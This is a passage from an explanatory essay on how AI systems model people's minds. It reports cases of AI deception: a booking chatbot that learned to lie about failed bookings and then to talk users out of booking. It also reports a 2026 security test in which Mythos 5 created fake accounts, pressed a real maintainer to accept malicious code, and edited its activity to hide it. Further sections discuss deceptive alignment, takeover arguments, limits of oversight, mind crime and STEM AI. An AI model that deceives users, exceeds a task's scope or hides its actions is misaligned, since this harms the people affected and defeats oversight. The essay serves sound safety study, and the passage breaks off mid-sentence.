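In that task, simulated users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic is harder to notice than the lie, because users would eventually discover that their flight had not been booked but might never suspect a question about the weather.

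The chatbot caused the user's false belief that the flight is booked. Whether this was deception depends on whether the chatbot did it intentionally. One way to apply "intentionally" to software is to ask whether the system chose its message because of the belief it would produce. If it did, it should choose a different message when the original would not produce that belief.

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to book a flight and the booking fails. If she can see only the chat, telling her that the flight is booked might have a 95% chance of convincing her. If she also has the airline's page open and it lists no booking, the chance might be 10%. Telling her that the page takes an hour to update might raise it to 60%. To choose the message most likely to convince her, a system has to predict what she will conclude from each one, given what she has already seen. A mental-state model lets it do this.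 A system that has only learned to report success after an error would send her the same message in both situations.

Williams and colleagues' training could have produced a chatbot that tried to influence users' beliefs or one that repeated a phrase that had worked before. None of the simulated users could see the booking tool, so both chatbots would have earned the same ratings. Researchers could tell them apart by letting some users see the tool's error, without further training, and checking whether the chatbot still lied to them.

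A single test of this kind would not be conclusive because, as in the debate over chimpanzees, a system could have a separate habit for each situation, including one for users who can see the error. This explanation is less plausible when the situations are more varied and less like anything in the training data. Aiming to create a particular false belief does seem to need a mental-state model, in the sense that a system without one would need experience of nearly every combination of message and prior knowledge.

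A system's own account of its intentions is not conclusive either. Williams and colleagues let one of their models write out its reasoning before it replied in the therapy conversations. The reasoning often described manipulating or deceiving users, nearly always supposedly for their own good, but the researchers did not treat this as firm evidence of intent.

Misleading statements can also be a by-product of making a chatbot more persuasive. The methods that did this in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues generally also made chatbots less accurate. When the researchers told the newer of two versions of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The persuasion reward model lowered the accuracy of open-weight models by about two percentage points. In the combination of conditions the researchers estimated to be most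 persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Most likely, a model pushed to supply many facts starts to supply false ones. Participants may have formed false beliefs, but the models did not need to select those beliefs or predict that participants would hold them.

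### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude Mythos 5 tried to mislead a particular person during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. The system had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, as it normally did in such tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

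AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake accounts, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the model's pursuit of the task.

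The fake accounts could put pressure on the maintainer only if the maintainer believed they were separate people who wanted the change. The editing suggests that Mythos 5 also responded to what others had begun to suspect. This is better evidence than the lie about the booking that Mythos 5 was modeling mental states, because it combined several steps that make sense only together and changed its approach when one of them failed. But language models are trained on many accounts of scams, in which fake supporters and hasty cover-ups are common. Mythos 5 could have followed a familiar script, adapting it to the replies it received, without separately representing what the maintainer believed.

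The model was also unsure who the maintainer was. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. They point out that a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The model's tactics covered both possibilities, since fake supporters might sway a person and the hidden instructions it planted might take over a coding assistant.

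Järviniemi and colleagues investigated whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They replayed the attack in an offline simulation. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

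With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section prohibiting attacks, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

The fact that the maintainer was real therefore meets only part of the standard for an explicit representation. The researchers could read it out by asking a question and could change the answer by changing the summary, but this did not change what the model did. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar gap between what it reported and what it predicted. A general failure to use the summary does not explain the gap in Mythos 5, since the instruction not to attack usually worked.

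Other models had the same gap to a lesser extent, though for some it depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. A direct question may prompt a model to consider something it would not otherwise consider during a difficult task. In many of the replays where models attacked, they never mentioned possible harm to real people in their reasoning.

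When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, its reasoning was biased. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they compared. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning", the term Williams and colleagues had used for their chatbot's tendency to justify whatever behavior had earned good ratings. If a model's reasoning tends to reach whatever conclusion suits its task, its references to "personas" are weak evidence of how it represented the maintainer when it chose to attack.

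Knowledge of people also does not explain why some models attacked and others did not. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI also built 100 new simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The successor is unlikely to have known much less about how to win over a maintainer, so the models probably differed more in what they were willing to do with that knowledge. However, Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

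The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence about whether the maintainer was real. That is separate from what the maintainer believed, because a system could have a detailed model of the beliefs of somebody it takes to be fictional, just as a person can plan carefully to fool a character in a game. To test for such a model, researchers could add to the summary that the maintainer already knows one person controls all the accounts. A system that tracks the maintainer's beliefs should then abandon the accounts and try something else, while one that follows a script might create more. Anthropic, which has access to the system's parameters, could also edit how the system encodes the maintainer's suspicions and see whether its next message changes to match.

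## Whether a simulated person could be a subject or an agent

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated seemed to rest on the assumption that nothing done to a simulated person could matter. It could matter if a good enough simulation of a person might have experiences of its own, which is the worry about mind crime. A separate worry is that a predictor of people might come to contain an unexpected agent, something that pursues goals. Researchers have already simulated more than a thousand real people, so one can ask how close such systems come to having experiences or containing agents.

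### Simulations of interviewed people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours about their life and opinions, producing about 6,500 words per person. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. The participants also took a set of surveys and played several economic games, and repeated them two weeks later.

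On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behavior, the simulations picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Participants repeated their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time, so Park and colleagues divide the simulations' rate by the participants' rate and report an accuracy of 85%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on this scale.

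Other researchers, who call such simulations digital twins, have found smaller benefits from personal data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested twins from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Those twins had already matched people's answers 87% as well as people matched their own, but nobody had compared them with simpler simulations. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies, which asked, for example, whether they would share a particular article. They ran the twins with all of a person's earlier answers, with 14 demographic facts, and with no personal information, then scored each answer by how close it was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. Random answers score 63% on average.

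*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on a Dutch survey panel but counted only exact matches. The 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper used Claude Opus 5.5 and added participants' survey answers to the interviews.

| Study | Measure | No personal data | Basic facts | Detailed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
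| Peng and colleagues | Closeness | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Exact matches | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 revision | Exact matches | Not given | 61% | 73% |

The benefit of detailed data probably depends on how closely the data relate to the questions. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The questions in Peng and colleagues' new studies often had little to do with the earlier answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, took both the personal data and the test questions from one German panel, and their best twins reached 78.8% on the closeness measure. When Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had older models fill in a personality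 questionnaire using people's social media posts, the posts did not consistently help.

Detailed data improved another measure more, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 with all the data, 0.15 with demographic facts and 0.08 with no data. Twins can rank people correctly and still get every answer wrong, as when two people answer 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best correlation was 0.59, so twins can do considerably better on this measure than Peng and colleagues found.

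These scores are weak evidence about whether a twin is anything like a person, because a stored copy of each participant's questionnaire from two weeks earlier would match 81.25% of the new answers, more than any of the simulations did.

### The mind crime argument

Bostrom named the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already set out the core of it in a 2008 blog post, *Nonperson Predicates*. With its assumptions written out, the argument is:

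1. A capable AI system that deals with people will look for the models that predict them most accurately.
2. Some of the most accurate models will work by simulation, going through steps like those in the person's own mind.
3. A computation that goes through enough of those steps has experiences or interests that matter morally, even though it runs on a computer.
4. The system will treat these models like any other hypotheses, running them through whatever situations it wants to test and deleting the ones that predict badly.

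If all four are true, a system could wrong a huge number of beings without affecting anything outside its own hardware. A system that tried 1,000 candidate models for each of eight billion people would run eight trillion models. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software is easy to copy exactly, so the number of models isn't limited by the number of people on Earth.

Yudkowsky supports the premise about simulation with an example from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with cycles and epicycles that looked little like the real solar system. Later models simulated a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, and were so accurate that astronomers could infer that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. *Mindcrime*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of an airplane, where a rough model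 needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineer's model has to simulate the air flowing over the wings.

Today's digital twins get most of their accuracy in simpler ways. Park and colleagues describe two. The language model may find the answer in the transcript, or it may combine what the person said with general knowledge, for example by inferring that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet points, accuracy in the revised study fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered it to 67.1%. Since the system does nearly as well with bullet points, it is probably not retracing anyone's thoughts.

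But the premise is about the most accurate models, and the twins are far from that. In the economic games, where people decided how much to share or whether to cooperate, none of the prompted simulations in the revised study did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own earlier choices were considerably more accurate predictors than either, so the simulations missed something predictable. If notes and general knowledge can't improve the predictions further, a more powerful system might have to model how a person weighs money against fairness. The pressure toward simulation would then grow with the demand for accuracy, as Yudkowsky expects. Alternatively, better data on how each person plays might be enough.

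One objection is that an efficient model would work with probabilities and summaries, and that these abstractions would keep it from being conscious. Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows this. He argues that an element representing something abstract is still a working part of the computation, and that the whole may still be sentient. His reply is fair, since nobody has shown that abstraction prevents consciousness, but it doesn't show that a model full of abstractions is likely to be conscious.

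He also doubts that an AI system capable of creating such beings would be clever enough to avoid doing so. Minds simpler than a human's may be able to suffer, so a fairly crude system could create one while trying to model its own programmers.

### A test for what is not a person

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that must return 1 for every computation that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for any other. Only a result of 0 is conclusive, and it means that the computation is not a person. When someone runs several such tests on a computation, a 0 from any one of them is enough to show that it is not a person.

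The definition makes the problem easier because it allows the test to return 1 for any number of programs that are not people. A test that always returns 1 meets the definition but is useless, since it would forbid every model. A slightly better test might return 0 for any program that has fewer than 1,000 numbers and runs through them once. It would clear the regression for electricity demand, which has about 200 coefficients, but not the far larger Chronos-2, although hardly anyone would think Chronos-2 is a person.

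The hard part is finding a test that can rule out consciousness in models complex enough to predict people well. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no nontrivial test. Developers could not safely leave the problem to an AI system, because it might run conscious computations while working out which computations are conscious.

A predicate for persons would also miss beings that can feel pain without being persons, such as mice. *Thoughts on Human Models* defines the worry in terms of beings that feel pain or pleasure. A simulation that reproduced only someone's distress, without their memories or plans, might pass a test for nonpersons and still be wrong to run.

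### Resemblance matters more than labeled beliefs

Mental-state models don't necessarily raise this worry more than other models do, even though they represent minds. The model that Doering and colleagues built for each simulated walker holds a table of 24 probabilities, one for each place that the walker may believe is open. This is as explicit as a model of beliefs can be. Adding a table of preferences and a rule for choosing a destination gives a complete mental-state model, and there is plainly nobody in it who could be wronged.

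A brain emulation would be at the other extreme. This hypothetical program would copy a particular brain neuron by neuron and compute how signals pass between the neurons. If it copied Ana's brain, it would go through the same steps as her brain, so it could be a person if any computation could. None of its parts would be labeled "believes the train is canceled", and researchers might have as much trouble finding that belief in it as in Ana's own brain.

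A model can predict a person accurately without resembling her in how it works. If an emulation of Ana and an enormous table of prerecorded answers gave identical replies to every question on a survey, both would predict her equally well, but the table would only look up its replies. Any worry about the emulation should therefore be about how it arrives at its answers. Arbital similarly ties the worry to how far a model's structure matches human cognition.

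The railway's rule for Ana is a behavior model that reproduces nothing that happens in her head. A very large behavior model could reproduce some of a person's thinking, if imitating how people think turned out to be the best way to predict what they do. Training on behavior alone doesn't rule this out, just as training on game moves alone didn't prevent Othello-GPT from encoding the board.

Representing beliefs is somewhat relevant. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* lists agency, theory of mind and self-awareness among the conditions an AI system would have to meet to be a person. On this view, a simulated Ana would need to be able to model other people's minds, as the real Ana does. But a system can store 24 of Ana's beliefs without having that ability.

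### Functionalists and skeptics

The premise that a computation could matter morally rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries typically cause and that leads a creature to protect itself and want the state to stop. If functionalism is right, a system made of silicon could feel pain just as one made of neurons can. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* gives a more cautious argument that does not depend on the details of functionalism. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them, and some possible AI systems would not differ from human beings in any relevant way. The paper concludes only that such systems could exist, not that anyone has built one or that a predictor would create one by accident.

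Skeptics deny that running the right program is enough for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and Yudkowsky's own example is open to the same objection, because a simulated Neptune has no gravity. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculator really does add, and they think minds are more like addition than like rain. Neither side has an experiment that would settle this. If consciousness depends on the physical makeup of brains, an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, however closely its processing matched a brain's.

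*Can machines be people* puts the burden of proof on those who think machines could be persons. It considers personhood in terms of ordinary moral life rather than processing, and suggests that machines would first have to become much more like human beings, with a far richer and subtler range of responses. By that standard, a program running silently inside a predictor would be a poor candidate for personhood, however closely it matched the workings of a brain.

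*The Interests of Digital Minds* argues that doubt does not excuse carelessness. It describes two pest exterminators who are about to fumigate a sealed building when one of them hears what might be knocking. Going ahead without knowing whether the sound is only the wind would obviously be reckless. The comparison fits a brain emulation, because its resemblance to a person is some evidence that it might be a subject. There is no such evidence for the table of 24 probabilities, and a developer who refused to run it would also have to give up most statistics.

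### Characters played by language models

The simulations by Park and colleagues are harder to classify. If a simulated participant were asked whether they were conscious, the model would presumably answer yes, because the real participant would. This answer is not evidence that the simulation is conscious. The model was trained on text by people who describe their experiences and is instructed to answer like one of them, so it would give the same answer whether or not it had experiences.

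It is also unclear who the subject would be. An actor who plays a man in agony is a subject but is not in agony. Similarly, a language model that plays Ana could have some kind of welfare unrelated to how Ana feels in the scene. The character could instead have welfare because the model computes enough of what goes on in a person like her, or neither the model nor the character may have any. Ward finds the evidence on whether today's language models meet the conditions for personhood "surprisingly inconclusive".

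The design of these simulations counts against treating each character as a separate being. All 1,052 characters run on the same model, and only the text in the prompt changes. Most of whatever could make one of them a subject is probably also present when the model writes a recipe. Concerns about these simulations should therefore extend to language models in general, and banning the interviews would do little to address them.

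Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins' answers were closer to those of the model without any personal data than to those of the people they represented. This fits the view that the simulated people are one system with superficial variations. But the revised study by Park and colleagues found the reverse when the simulations had both an interview and survey answers. Those simulations agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. Simulations are becoming more distinct from the generic model, although the better agreement with real people could still come entirely from better use of the information supplied about them.

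### Goal-directed search inside a predictor

To predict what Ana will do when her line closes, a predictor may have to search for routes that serve her goal of getting to her office. In 2023, Yudkowsky made the general point that a system that can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way.

This is true of some predictors already, since the inverse-planning model of Ana's lunch contains a planner. Habit models get by without one.

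Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a planner is not yet an agent. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan. If the plan consists of emails that would order a thousand computers, no computers arrive until something sends the emails. A predictor uses the plan only to estimate what a person will do. A company could turn the predictor into an agent by connecting it to an email account. Peng and colleagues mention twins that negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf among the possible applications, and these too would be agents because someone had made them so.

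Cohen and Hutter also give a simple argument for the safety of imitation in general. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, which training for imitation strongly penalizes. The argument covers only extinction, so a system that faithfully imitated a swindler would still swindle people.

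### The attention director

The more troubling possibility is that the predictor develops a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter restate an argument of this kind from another 2008 post by Yudkowsky:

1. To imitate people, a system predicts what they would do.
2. Really good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately.
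4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after taking complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realize this and do it.

In Ana's case, the attention director might choose whether to use the next moment of computation on her calendar or on the weather. The argument is that it could also find a more drastic option, getting every train canceled, which would make predicting whether Ana boards trivial if it could do it.

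Cohen and Hutter object that "most" in step 4 is too loose to cover this goal, and they reject step 5. An accurate prediction is a short-term goal, whereas seizing power is useful mainly in the long run. Their main objection concerns what the attention director would believe about its own actions, and they compare two models it could have. In Model N, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, its choices change the state of a physical computer on Earth, which in turn affects the outside world. Both models can include everything there is to know about Ana and the railway, and they differ only in whether the attention director's choices can affect Ana and the railway.

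Everything the attention director has experienced fits both models, because computers are built so that a calculation has no visible outside effect until it is finished. Model N is simpler, since it leaves out a connection that has never shown up in experience. Suppose that Model M takes $k$ more bits to describe, and that a learner halves a model's initial weight for every extra bit. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{experience})}{P(N \mid \text{experience})} = 2^{-k}$$

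Model M needs 20 more bits than Model N, so it gets about a millionth of the weight. If an attention director believes Model N, it has no reason to look for ways to cancel trains.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than a good model of Earth, even one that already includes the computer on which the predictor runs. A model of Earth includes only what the attention director actually does. Choosing between actions also requires predicting what would happen if the attention director did something else, and a model of Earth doesn't supply the rules that connect those imagined choices to the state of a particular machine.

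This shows that $k$ is above zero, but not that it is large. A predictor trained on the internet has learned a great deal about computers, data centers and AI systems, and it may need only a short addition to identify one of them as the machine that its choices affect. With three extra bits, Model M would have an eighth of the weight of Model N, which is enough for a careful planner to take into account. Real neural networks do not weigh hypotheses by counting bits, and nobody knows how closely their training approximates this kind of weighting.

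The goal could also differ from accurate prediction. In deceptive alignment, a goal-directed process inside the network imitates people well during training only so that training leaves it alone, and later pursues something else. Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove such a process. They argue that another part of the network must already be computing what a human would do, and the deceptive process only approves the result every time, so training should replace it with something simpler or more useful. They are less confident in this argument than in their others because it depends on how the network is built.

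Digital twins provide a little evidence on a related dispute. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn to act optimally where it should have learned to act as a human would, because optimal behavior is often simpler to describe. Cohen and Hutter answer that an advanced imitator could easily tell the two apart. The twins of Peng and colleagues sometimes failed to act as their humans would. They correctly answered factual questions that their humans got wrong, and they did not show some familiar irrational habits of shoppers. These errors are far less serious than seizing power. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model directly on participants' responses, it no longer favored the selfishly rational choice in the economic games and was too generous instead, so the original error may come from chatbots' other training rather than from imitation.

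That other training is the main reason the reply is only partly reassuring. Cohen and Hutter defend systems trained only to imitate, but they consider agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term a serious danger. Most digital twins run on chatbot models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. If that training rewards results that come many steps after an action, the system does observe its actions changing the world, and Model N no longer fits its experience.

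## The proposal to keep AI to physics and mathematics

Cohen and Hutter hope that a predictor of people would never learn that its choices affect the outside world. A more drastic precaution is to build systems that contain as little information about people as possible.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described such a system, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it never models anything else. They might use it to work out how proteins fold or how to build microscopic machines. It would have trouble deceiving its developers because it would have almost no information about them.

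Hubinger pointed out several weaknesses. Training on science problems would not give the system good goals, and a very capable STEM AI might solve its problems better by taking resources from people. The plan depends on the system never considering this. A system that thinks only about physics could also design another system that thinks about people. A STEM AI could not help researchers align later systems with what people want, and it might speed up the technology needed to build dangerous AI without making that AI safer.

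### Garrabrant's case for a strict line

Garrabrant defended a similar plan in 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. He thought it plausible that AI could do superhuman science without modeling people, that this would be safer, and that the resulting discoveries could be enough to "save the world". He gave that last claim only a small chance, but thought all three claims were likely enough to be true together that the plan deserved far more attention than it was getting.

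Garrabrant's main reason had changed since *Thoughts on Human Models*, which warned that modeling people is close to manipulating them. He now explained that by "close" he meant mainly that an overseer looking inside a system could not tell which it was doing. He worried less that the system would drift from one to the other. He guessed that after 20 years of hard work, researchers might be able to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people for legitimate reasons from one that plans to manipulate them.

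If he is right, the restriction should exclude all human modeling, even though much of it is harmless. Airports restrict liquids in hand luggage for a similar reason. Older scanners could detect a bottle but could not reliably distinguish a liquid explosive from shampoo. Some airports have relaxed the rule since buying better scanners, and better tools for looking inside AI systems would likewise weaken the case for excluding all human modeling.

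Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 stretches of reasoning about people, 10 of which involve planning manipulation. A poor tool catches 60% of those 10 but also flags 40% of the other 990. The overseer has to investigate 402 alarms, only six of them correct, and misses four plans. If the system is not supposed to reason about people at all, all 1,000 stretches are violations. If a tool catches 95% of violations and its mistakes are independent, it would miss two in a row only once in 400 times. A plan that took several stretches would therefore rarely escape notice.

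The example of Ana's lunch supports part of this argument. The noodle bar's owner and the inspector could use the same model of her, so finding that model inside a system would not reveal what the system used it for. But the owner and the inspector want different things, and a tool that could read a system's objective might tell them apart.

Recognizing when a system is thinking about people may also be harder than Garrabrant hoped. Language models track beliefs partly with mechanisms they also use for fiction and hypothetical situations, and a physics system might need something similar to compare rival theories. Garrabrant compared the check he wanted to testing whether a credit-scoring network's last layer reveals applicants' race. He thought the check would have to measure something like mutual information with people, but that nobody had yet invented the right concept. He was also unsure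 whether a system could do powerful science without reasoning about agents in general. He considered such reasoning dangerous too, though less so than reasoning about humans.

### Shah's replies

Shah agreed that systems are harder to oversee when their tasks come close to manipulation. But he objected to treating human modeling as all or nothing, and preferred a scale from 0 to 10 on which a system's position depends mainly on its task. A system that plans marketing campaigns has to understand people however its developers train it, while a physics system hardly needs to, even if it learns from human feedback.

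Garrabrant answered that many safety methods have people judge a system's reasoning as well as its results. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Systems trained this way on physics would learn some physics, but also what their judges find convincing. Shah said he had not appreciated this point before and had begun with a stronger claim. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he suggested that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by 10 but increase it by only about 1% in a marketing system. On those numbers, most of the human modeling in the physics system would come from the attempt to make it safe.

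Shah still wanted the feedback. Without it, a system has to discover for itself how to reason, in a process more like evolution, and may end up reasoning in ways nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger of his plan and said he didn't know which danger was greater. He thought researchers should try to reduce both, because they are different kinds of danger.

Shah mostly accepted that a STEM AI somewhat smarter than people could not carry out a successful betrayal if it knew nothing about them. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly and turn on them. Shah was therefore more afraid of STEM AI than of the alternative at very high levels of capability. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on STEM AI forever. He saw it as a way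 to reach technology, such as reliable brain scanning, that might make a safer approach possible.

Shah had earlier objected, in response to the 2019 post, that systems without human models would not be very useful. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things a system might do. Picking out one behavior from about a million takes 20 bits, and a system with only 10 would still have about a thousand candidates. The most useful systems need many bits, and Shah argued that having them amounts to understanding people well. The objection is weaker in mathematics, where a formal statement of the problem can supply most of the bits, than in medicine, where a drug has to suit the people who take it as well as bind to the right protein.

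By the end of the conversation, Shah was slightly more interested in avoiding human models but still wouldn't have put resources into it. He thought human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely as avoiding human models to work as a complete plan. He did favor steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### Four systems under the rule

A rule against human models could forbid any information about people, any task outside science and engineering, or any model of mental states. These three versions would classify four familiar kinds of system differently.

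| System | No information about people | Only science and engineering tasks | No mental-state models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand forecast | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Transit planner | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Theorem prover trained on human proofs | Excluded | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Chatbot | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if inspectors can find the model |

The strictest version of the proposal forbids even the demand forecast. Almost none of the worries apply to that forecast, so forbidding it would give up a useful system for very little extra safety.

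It also forbids the transit planner. A planner that uses only passenger totals, and whose designs engineers can test against measured journey times, is nearly as harmless as the demand forecast. If its developers also train it on which designs the city's inspectors approved, the worry about audits applies again, but a rule about tasks would still allow the planner because its job is engineering.

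A theorem prover works only on mathematics, but the human proofs it trains on contain information about mathematicians, such as which steps they find too obvious to write down. This matters little if a computer program checks every step, because the program will reject a gap however the proof is written. If human referees grade the proofs instead, the prover can raise its score by putting gaps where referees tend not to look. Training the prover by self-play, as developers have done with Go programs, would remove the information that comes from human proofs but not what the prover learns from the referees' grades.

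Either of the stricter rules would exclude the chatbot, but a ban on mental-state models might not, because inspectors could fail to find the model of mental states it had learned. That ban would also allow the adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues, which needed only a model of behavior.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can try to keep a system ignorant of a subject by removing that subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and their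 general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The filtering also held up well through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text.

However, the filtered models still did well on questions about the missing subject when given a passage that contained the answer. A physics system that knew nothing about people might similarly start reasoning about people as soon as it read about them.

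Filtering out individual words works better than filtering out whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and word fragments from the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, did not noticeably suffer from the word-level filtering.

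A model can still learn from the little that a filter misses, though. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from scraps in a few of its English training documents. Information about people would be far harder to remove than French or medicine. A filter would have to drop novels, history and news, and even a physics paper shows what its authors expected their readers to find convincing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of how people think is spread through almost everything they write, so filtering ordinary text probably cannot remove it.

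Developers could instead start from data that is not text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences, which contain hardly any information about human behavior. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models somewhat worse at predicting those proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly changed performance on other proteins. But further training on the missing proteins almost entirely removed this difference. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing for this cost at most about $80.

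In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder. They filtered out medical documents and also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text.

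These experiments support Shah's point that a system could quickly learn what its developers had left out. But in each experiment, people chose the missing data and ran the extra training. A STEM AI would need a reason to learn about people and a source of information about them. Cutting it off from the internet may therefore protect people as much as filtering its training data does.

### Scientist AI

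Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. Despite its name, it is not a STEM AI, because it may predict anything, including what people will do and how a deceptive agent would behave. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities. They also suggest that even a system with goals might be safe enough if it knew only one field, although several such systems could collude.

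Scientist AI would treat most text as evidence about the people who wrote it. If someone writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the system would record that this person made the claim and separately estimate whether it is true. It should therefore be able to predict that a user believes the claim and still give it a low probability.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the argument about goals. They require that training never reward a predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. A predictor can then forecast the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

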